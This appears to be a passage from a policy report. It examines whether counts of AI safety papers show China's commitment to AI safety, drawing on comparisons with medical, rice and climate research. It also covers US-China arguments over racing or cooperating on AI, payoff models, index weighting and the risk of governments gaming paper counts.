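Even a leader's sincere concern may not change what the rest of the government does. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support for cooperation on AI leads to "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. Within China, too, Xi can warn about loss of control, but someone in the government still needs the skill to recognise a dangerous model and the authority to stop its release. China's safety papers suggest that it has people with the skill, but whether any of them will get the authority depends largely on the planned law.

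## Have paper counts revealed national priorities in other fields?

There is no agreed measure of how much AI safety research a country needs. Medicine, farming and climate science have decades of papers and separate figures on disease, harvests and emissions, so researchers in those fields can check whether a country's papers match its needs and, sometimes, its government's later actions.

### Health

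The best evidence in favour of paper counts comes from medicine. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compares the burden of 111 conditions with about 3.8 million medical articles. It uses World Health Organization estimates of burden for 2002 and 2004, in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and articles from the years that followed. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to disease or disability.

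Within countries, diseases with a heavier health burden received more research. For every 10 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a country lost to a disease, its researchers published 73.9% more articles on that disease and ran nearly five times as many clinical trials. The estimate for articles is imprecise (95% confidence interval 17% to 131%). Few countries lose 10 million DALYs to a single condition, and a loss of 1 million corresponds to roughly 6% more articles. Large countries also have more of every illness and more researchers, which may explain part of the link. But the increase in articles hardly changed, at 72.4%, when Evans and colleagues allowed for earlier publications.

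Worldwide, the link between disease burden and article counts disappeared. According to the abstract, a heavier global burden went with significantly fewer articles of every type, but the detailed results show a clear negative link only for clinical trials, and even that faded after accounting for earlier papers. The potential market for treatment was a better predictor, with each additional $10 billion associated with 3.6% more articles. Rich countries do most of the world's medical research and mainly study their own illnesses, so diseases of the poor get little attention.

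AI safety probably resembles the global case more than the national one. If a model escaped control or helped someone make a pathogen, the harm could reach every country, so researchers lack the local reason to study it that they have for a disease common in their own country. Even a close match between research and need would be weak evidence of commitment, because a government can fund plenty of research on lung cancer and still refuse to tax cigarettes.

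### Rice

Ciarli and Ràfols (2018), in *The Relation between Research Priorities and Societal Demands*, looked for a similar match in farming. They sorted more than 100,000 papers on rice from 1983 to 2012 into six topics and compared 17 countries, using an index of specialisation:

specialisation = topic's share of the country's rice papers ÷ topic's share of the world's rice papers

A value above 1 means a country concentrates on the topic more than the world does. If safety is 2% of AI research worldwide, the same calculation for AI safety gives about 0.75 for China and 2.25 for the United States.

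Some countries studied their own problems. Those with low rice yields specialised in plant nutrition, traditional genetics and farming practices. But countries where people got more of their calories from rice did relatively less research on rice as food, and those that used a lot of pesticide did relatively less on pests and weeds. Genomics had the largest share of recent papers and the weakest connection with national needs, although countries with more undernourished people specialised in it. New techniques probably drew geneticists to the subject regardless of what local farmers needed, much as large language models have drawn computer scientists.

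Ciarli and Ràfols used paper counts to estimate research priorities because data on rice funding were scarce. To test this method, they compared grants and papers in the United States and found that diseases and crops with more funding also had more papers. This supports using papers to estimate how one country divides its research money between topics, but it is weaker support for comparing countries, which may have different funders and publishing habits. Ciarli and Ràfols also warned that publications miss many field experiments and much of the research done by companies.

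### The Sustainable Development Goals

In 2015 the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, on subjects from poverty to climate. STRINGS, a project led by the University of Sussex and University College London, compared countries' research with their progress towards the goals. *Countries' research priorities in relation to the Sustainable Development Goals* (Confraria, Ciarli and Noyons, 2022), written for the project, used 80 indicators to score how far each country was from the best performers on 16 of the goals.

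The researchers found that countries with bigger problems specialised, or were starting to specialise, in the relevant research for only four goals: poverty, hunger, clean water, and industry and infrastructure. A chapter of the project's own report, *STI-SDG alignment across countries* (Confraria, Ciarli and colleagues, 2022), lists health instead of industry. For most goals, the researchers found either no clear relationship or a mismatch. For example, the countries with the most wasteful consumption were mostly rich countries that didn't specialise in studying it.

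A country's past research predicted its current research far better than its need did. Need alone explained about 5% of the variation in specialisation. Adding each country's specialisation about five years earlier and its papers per person raised this to 82%. A high share of safety papers may therefore partly reflect choices universities made long before the current government took office.

The climate results show even more clearly that more papers need not mean more restraint. Countries whose climate scores were getting worse, including China, Vietnam and Turkey, were shifting their research towards climate. Researchers there may have been responding to a growing problem.

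All these comparisons depend on which papers count as relevant. In *Mapping scholarly publications related to the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki wrote their own search rules for six goals and compared the results with those from the publisher Elsevier's rules, using the same database and years. For every goal, fewer than 25% of the papers found by either search were found by both. When Armitage and colleagues loosened their rules, the overlap rose to at most 56%, for health, where each search still found more than 400,000 papers that the other did not.

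The two searches used different criteria for relevance. For climate action, Elsevier accepted any paper containing the phrase "climate change", while Armitage and colleagues required the phrase to appear alongside terms such as "adaptation" or "mitigation". In some of the rankings, the positions of large research nations, including China and the United Kingdom, depended on which search was used. Both teams had the United Nations' official targets to work from. AI safety has no such list, so the large differences between ETO's count and Concordia's are unsurprising.

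### China's climate papers followed its policy

SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) concluded that China appears increasingly focused on two of the four main existential risks, climate change and AI. Its evidence on AI included a growing number of research papers. China's climate record is long enough to show whether papers or policy came first.

For years, China resisted foreign pressure to limit its emissions. Chan explains that officials were mainly worried about having enough energy, since peak demand for electricity in the 1980s and 1990s often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold back the country's development.

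Chan places a major turning point in the mid-2000s, when twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their 2006 report found that worsening droughts and other effects were already threatening ecosystems and food supplies. The table shows later policy alongside research figures from *China's Climate Change Research Contributions from a Global Perspective* (Budian and Baark, 2025), which counted English-language articles.

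| Period | Chinese policy | Chinese climate research |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Binding target to cut energy use per unit of GDP by about 20%; national climate policy published in 2007 | Few papers; one or two state-funded projects on climate policy a year before 2009 |
| 2011–2015 | Climate named as a research funding priority; first binding target for carbon emissions per unit of GDP | 30 such projects in 2011; papers start to increase |
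| 2016–2023 | Pledge in 2020 to reach peak emissions before 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2060 | Rapid growth; China overtakes the United States in 2023 |
| 2025 | First pledge to cut total emissions, by 7–10% from their peak by 2035 | China already publishes the most papers |

China's energy policy began to disrupt factories before its climate papers multiplied. As the 2010 deadline for the energy target approached, some local governments cut power to factories to meet it. The government had other reasons to save energy, so the policy wasn't purely a sacrifice for the climate. But an analyst who judged China's interest in climate change by its papers that year would have missed a policy strong enough to stop production.

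The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, supported 54.7% of the Chinese climate papers that Budian and Baark found. In this case, a rise in papers did reflect a national priority, though the count lagged behind it by years.

China's growing scientific capacity also contributed. The Quincy Institute reports that China now produces nearly twice as much research as the United States across all subjects. The two countries published similar numbers of climate papers in 2023, so if that ratio was roughly the same then, climate's share of American research was nearly twice its share of Chinese research.

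China's emissions rose for most of the period when papers surged. Its targets limited emissions per unit of GDP, so total emissions could still rise if the economy grew fast enough (The Diplomat, 2025). The definitions used in records of conduct can also change. According to the London School of Economics, China previously based its measure of carbon intensity on energy alone but now includes non-energy industrial emissions.

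### American research and American policy

From 2000 to 2023, American researchers published 28.9% of the world's English-language climate papers, the highest share of any country and nearly twice China's 15.3%. American climate policy changed direction several times over roughly the same period. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emissions limits. It joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020 and returned in 2021. It left again on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the underlying United Nations climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

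Researchers couldn't have stopped and restarted their work quickly enough to reflect those changes. By October 2026, a United Nations report had named the United States as a big reason the world was losing ground on climate (AP, *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*, 2026).

American emissions have nevertheless fallen since the mid-2000s, largely because power companies replaced coal with cheaper gas. The United States looks better on emissions than on treaties, but the fall isn't strong evidence of commitment either, since cheap gas would have displaced coal even without any concern about the climate.

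### Research as a cause of later commitment

The 2006 assessment may have influenced Chinese climate policy more than thousands of later papers did. Its influence came from its subject, the danger to China itself, and from the agencies that produced it. But because it was a government report in Chinese, a search for English-language journal articles, like Budian and Baark's, would miss it.

How much the research changed is debatable. The Chinese government must already have been somewhat concerned about climate change to assign twelve agencies to it, and its leaders also had reasons unrelated to the climate to want clean technology. In 2007, a year after the report, President Hu Jintao was still saying that developed countries should cut emissions first and that economic development was the priority for developing ones. The research probably strengthened a weak commitment and helped turn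 a foreign demand into a domestic concern, but it is unlikely to have created the commitment alone.

Something similar may be happening with AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's interest to a small group of scientists who raised concerns in the late 2010s, years before Concordia's monthly series began. Leading Chinese figures later attended Britain's 2023 summit and joined an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This helped make safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though it ranked below economic growth. Any influence these scientists had began when there were very few papers to count.

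In March 2026, AI safety appeared in a Chinese Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a special edition of Concordia's newsletter. These plans shape budgets as well as policy. If this one works as the 2011 plan did for climate, the state should soon fund many more projects that name AI safety, and another increase in papers should follow. Researchers could check this within a few years by counting grants. But the number of safety papers was already growing before the plan, and those papers may have helped get safety into it.

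A researcher's motive matters less to whether a paper can influence officials than to whether it is evidence of commitment. A professor may study loss of control only to get promoted, but the results can still alarm a minister who reads them. A growing body of papers could therefore make future commitment more likely while revealing little about current commitment. But it doesn't guarantee that commitment will come or last, as American climate policy shows.

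### Why AI safety may turn out differently

Climate policy developed slowly enough for research to catch up. China made climate a funding priority five years after its national assessment, and it took another twelve years to overtake the United States in climate papers. *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (Fu and Waltman, 2021) cites an earlier study which found that the number of climate papers worldwide doubled every five to six years between 1980 and 2014. Concordia's count of Chinese frontier AI safety papers grew about ninefold in under three years, and developers can replace their leading models several times in that period. If officials took five years to respond to a warning about AI, they would be making rules for systems that few people still used.

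AI safety also lacks a measure of need like DALYs or tonnes of carbon. Evans and colleagues could compare papers with years of life already lost, but the worst AI accidents haven't happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Nobody can say whether safety should make up 1.5% of a country's AI research or 15%, so a low share can't by itself show that a country is neglecting its needs.

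The comparison with climate is harder still because the most capable AI models mostly belong to private developers, who decide what to train and when to release it. China could set energy targets for its provinces and state-owned power companies, then check the results against electricity records. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without a power company's permission, but researchers can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. A developer that refuses can keep them from finding a danger that might persuade a government to act.

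## How are the counts used to argue for racing or for cooperating?

People already use claims about China's commitment to AI safety to argue over what the United States should do. Some conclude that the United States has to keep racing, and others that the two countries can work on the problem together. Climate researchers, by contrast, could compare decades of papers with decades of policy.

### The race argument

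Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the argument for racing as people often put it to him:

1. The United States must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. So the United States can't slow down.

Thompson, an American journalist, doesn't endorse this. He complains that people who defend America's strategy on these grounds often start by admitting they don't know much about China, so he interviewed a dozen experts on the country.

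The argument for racing holds only if China would keep going even when the United States was ready to stop. If China merely refuses to slow down alone, its position is the same as America's, and the two could agree to slow down together.

An advocate of racing could cite ETO's 1% safety share for 2017–2021 to argue that China has too little interest in safety to slow down for it. But prominent advocates have mostly made their case without citing publication counts. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it was important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) relays both remarks from Reuters in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Both men took China's determination to compete for granted,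 so they didn't need evidence about its research.

Paper counts can also be read in opposite ways. Semafor treated safety's small share of AI research as a cause for concern, but the same article noted that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, could find 30,000 safety papers in five years impressive for such a young field.

Some people who promote the idea of an AI race stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then described a contest at least as important as the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. Booz Allen's interest in military spending is a reason to check that claim, although China did publish the plan.

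Thompson's experts disagreed about how hard China is racing. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about building human-level AI than most people believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. If he is right, China's low safety share may partly reflect a plan to copy American safeguards. Because followers depend on the leader, slower frontier progress in America would probably slow China somewhat too, even without an agreement.

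Others doubt that the two countries are in the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. The more China focuses on putting AI into factories, the less the United States would lose by delaying its most powerful models.

### A case built on how models behave

Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that Chinese AI is a serious threat to American security, citing what the models can do rather than counts of safety papers. Remler led AI policy in a State Department technology office before joining the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Coefficient Giving paid for *Red Lines* and has also given heavily to the parent center of ETO, which counted safety papers.

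The report assesses the abilities, design and security flaws of models from seven Chinese developers. One prominent finding is that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models, the same figure as in the US government's 2025 tests. Remler also argues that China's AI rules are "not about safety in the Western sense" and exist to keep the technology under the party's authority.

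This is much better evidence of the danger from Chinese models than a paper count is, because an attacker uses the model, not the literature. It is weaker evidence about whether China would slow down. A developer that releases a poorly protected model because safeguards cost money and customers don't ask for them might still obey an order to stop training.

Remler's account of the party's power suggests that an order from Beijing to slow AI development would work. Companies have to register their public AI products with the internet regulator, and in Remler's view none has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the party. Remler finds Chinese AI threatening because of these powers, but they would also help Beijing enforce a slowdown if it ever wanted one.

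The six recommendations in *Red Lines* cover testing Chinese models, warning users about them, sharing information with allies and publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. None of them involves building American AI faster. Remler also criticises the "AI race" framing, arguing that policy based on who is ahead leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. All of Remler's evidence is consistent with wanting the United States to slow down.

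### The cooperation argument

The argument for cooperation also has four steps:

1. Chinese scientists and officials worry about some of the same AI dangers as Americans do.
2. China has people who can do competent work on those dangers.
3. Rivals who face the same danger can do useful work on it together.
4. So the United States and China can do useful work on AI safety together.

Some people go further and conclude that the two countries could agree to slow down. That doesn't follow from these premises, because two governments can share a worry and each still prefer to keep going while the other stops.

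In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (August 2025), Tse argued against the view that America needn't bother with AI safety because China doesn't, which he attributed to American policy and technology circles in general. Most of his evidence concerned the Chinese government. Xi Jinping had chaired a Politburo study session on AI, the national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics, and regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. Tse added that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year.

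The doubling is consistent with Concordia's own series, which rose from nearly 15 papers a month in early 2024 to about 36 in June 2025. "Doubling" sounds more impressive than "about 21 more papers a month", though both describe the same change. The removed products are harder to interpret, because many may have been removed for breaking rules on political content, which have little to do with accidents.

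Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025), so he was citing his own organisation's count to support a policy it promotes. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* describes a senior Concordia manager who likewise both publishes research on AI safety in China and works on international cooperation, including unofficial dialogues.

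This double role could affect Concordia's results without any falsification, because Concordia chooses which papers qualify and can report growth where a sceptic would report the share. But it has also published several findings that don't help its case. It reported in its newsletter that a major state think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority, and it found in its risk monitor that safety against loss of control had stagnated. A sensible reader would use Concordia's list of papers, which anyone can check, and be more careful with its conclusions from them.

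Tse and Ng appeared together in May 2024 on a Carnegie Council podcast also called *The State of AI Safety in China*. The programme's description summarised the case for cooperation: AI safety was much more advanced in China than most people realised, and international coordination was "therefore quite possible".

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment article, was more cautious. It listed research papers among the signs of growing Chinese concern about AI safety, but noted that China's leading companies had published relatively little safety work. Sheehan thought Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling behind the United States as about AI safety, and he called binding agreements on frontier AI a long shot. But he thought narrow technical cooperation might be possible, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union technology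 for preventing accidental nuclear detonations.

One of Sheehan's examples shows how a single paper can matter more than the total. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directed a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on controlling artificial general intelligence. It warned that an AI able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities, with catastrophic results unless people took countermeasures. Gao was also the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. His paper counts the same as any other, although he could put its argument to the country's leaders. By July 2024, however, Gao was describing artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility.

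### Would better evidence about China change the decision to race?

Safety papers reveal very little about whether China would slow down. Better evidence would be useful, but how much it should affect American policy depends on what each country would gain or lose by racing or cooperating.

People often describe the AI competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In that case, learning that China was sincerely worried about AI risk would give the United States no reason to slow down alone. To slow down, it would need an agreement it could check and enforce.

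The alternative is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table gives invented payoffs for the United States, with higher numbers being better.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows down | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 8 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability that China slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 4. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. If racing while China slows down were worth 12 instead of 8, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better whatever the value of *p*.

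In the earlier example of 100 countries, an increase in safety papers raised the chance that a country was committed from 40% to 47%, while a costly act raised it to 77%. If being committed meant being willing to slow down, the United States would still race after seeing the increase in papers, but not after seeing the costly act.

The result also depends heavily on how bad it would be to fall behind. If slowing down while China raced were worth 3 instead of 0, the threshold would drop from two-thirds to one-third, and the United States should slow down at the original 40%, before looking at any papers. Bessent has said that it would all be over if America lost AI to China. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma was real, but he doubted that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage, and said that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. This disagreement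 affects the case for racing more than any plausible revision of China's safety share would.

China's reactions to proposals for a slowdown are more direct evidence about restraint than publication counts are. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report that American executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in June and July 2026. Chinese media gave these calls some coverage, and the government made no statement. Officials responded harshly only in September, after an essay by Dario Amodei combined a call for a slowdown with tighter chip controls and criticism of the Communist Party.

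Sheehan and Zhuang found that most Chinese technology and policy experts were sceptical of a slowdown, doubting either Amodei's motives or whether it could work. But some influential people said to them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and were interested in slowing the pace as one response. These conversations are hard to verify, and the people may not speak for the leadership. They are still better evidence of willingness to slow down than even a large number of papers on jailbreaks, because they are directly about giving up speed.

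### Finding subjects for joint work

Joint safety work requires much less of two countries than a joint slowdown does. They have to study some of the same problems, understand each other's methods and have competent people to send. Papers are good evidence of all three. An American team can repeat the experiment in a Chinese study of self-copying agents to check the result, whatever the researchers' motives were. Sheehan noted in 2024 that Chinese safety papers often built on work from Western universities, and ETO found that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was among the ten leading institutions for highly cited safety research.

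Official documents can also show where Chinese and American interests overlap. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 of them, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The team read each document in its original language and labelled passages line by line according to the risk or policy discussed, which produced 430 quotations. Two researchers then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

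| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, bringing experts and interested groups together |
| Moderate | Poor robustness, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, controls on inputs, pilot projects |

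The strongest agreement was on subjects that hardly anyone opposes. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was lower because American and Chinese documents used similar words for different concerns. American documents addressed how much an AI would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. China's standards body, TC260, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and removed the mention from a later draft.

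The American half of the comparison is out of date. Federal executive documents supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, and a prominent one, President Biden's 2023 order, was revoked by President Trump after Siddiqui and colleagues had finished their analysis. The method would be easy to repeat on newer documents. Siddiqui and colleagues also found many of the Chinese government documents through Concordia's 2023 report, so Concordia's choices influenced this study too. Siddiqui worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in finding things for them to discuss.

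*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks because its own security required it, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange warnings and methods for testing dangerous abilities. Some tests are close to instructions for building the ability, so Sheehan would share only techniques that help safety much more than capability. His example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which Americans should want even an adversary to adopt.

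Sheehan's plan doesn't require trust. The Americans shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but in a dialogue they can often tell whether the officials have thought seriously about the problem. Safety papers can help the Americans decide beforehand whom to invite and what to ask. Sheehan would also refuse to loosen chip controls in exchange for safety measures, because he thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly.

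Chinese experts have suggested similar subjects. Concordia's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected several proposals in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises for AI emergencies, and shared terminology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both sides to share testing methods and incident reports, but said China wouldn't accept a framework the United States had defined alone.

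### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in May 2024 and didn't formally discuss the subject again for two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting makes it harder to follow Sheehan's advice to keep safety separate from bargaining over chips.

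Later that month the two leaders agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Before the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

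The competition has continued despite this. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and a few days earlier the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

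The governments reached this point without settling whether China is committed to AI safety. An incident channel is useful to a country that distrusts its rival, perhaps more so than to one that doesn't. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials supported the talks because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Someone who accepts the whole argument for racing could support the dialogue for the same reason.

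### How indices turn papers into scores

Paper counts also reach policymakers through national rankings, where they are harder to notice. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines dozens of indicators of a country's strength in AI, including research output, and lets users change the weights. The AGILE Index rates how countries govern AI and also includes research papers among its inputs. It is led by Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who argued in People's Daily for slowing down slightly.

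An index of this kind usually converts each indicator to a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The choice of paper indicator can then decide the ranking. For example, papers might count for 20% of a safety index in which the United States, China and the United Kingdom all score 60 out of 100 on everything else. The paper scores in the table are based on ETO's figures for 2019–2024. The leading country gets 100, and the others are scored in proportion.

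| Paper indicator | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety papers | 68.0 | 59.5 | 52.2 |
| Safety share | 68.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 |
| None | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

China is 7 points ahead of Britain if the index uses total papers and 8 points behind if it uses the safety share. Without papers, all three countries score the same. Each country's laws, testing and developers are the same in every row. A minister who saw only the final scores might think one country governed AI better, when the whole difference came from its universities' papers. Publishing each indicator separately, and showing the ranking without papers, would make that mistake less likely.

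### Could a government buy a better count?

Governments, like professors, can game a measure they are rewarded for, as Goodhart's law predicts. If foreign officials, investors or index compilers rewarded countries for publishing on AI safety, a government could improve its reputation by paying for papers, which is much easier than delaying a model.

Matching the American share of AI papers that are about safety might not cost China much. To do so for 2019–2024 without changing its total number of AI papers, China would have needed about 20,800 safety papers, 14,000 more than it published. Chinese universities once paid researchers a bonus of about $1,000 for a paper in *PLOS One*. At that rate, bonuses for 14,000 papers would come to $14 million over six years, far less than the £100 million that Britain initially gave its AI safety taskforce. This estimate covers only the bonuses and assumes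 that researchers on existing salaries would change subject to earn them.

Some researchers wouldn't have to change subject to be counted. The LessWrong conference survey classified papers by their titles and abstracts. In a similar survey, an engineer with a better image classifier could add a few sentences about safe deployment to the abstract, and the paper might be counted. Analysts would then see a sudden rise in safety research, although only the wording had changed.

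Governments have so far had little reason to inflate their counts of safety papers. The old Chinese bonuses did not depend on a paper's subject, and the 2026 talks have dealt with incidents, testing and weapons, not publication totals. Governments would have more reason to do so if, for example, a country's access to chips depended on its score in a safety index.

Safety research that a government funds for publicity can still train people and produce useful results. A doctoral student who spends four years learning to test models for deception gains that skill whether the ministry wanted safer AI or a better ranking. The student may later persuade officials to care about safety, as some Chinese scientists seem to have done already.

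The strength of the reply depends on what the government funds. Doctoral places and permanent posts produce specialists, while a bonus for each paper encourages researchers to write whatever is quickest, and relabelling abstracts doesn't train anyone. Analysts could distinguish these cases by tracking what the authors publish over the next few years. If most of them published one safety paper while the money lasted and then returned to image classifiers, the country would have risen in the rankings but gained very few safety researchers.
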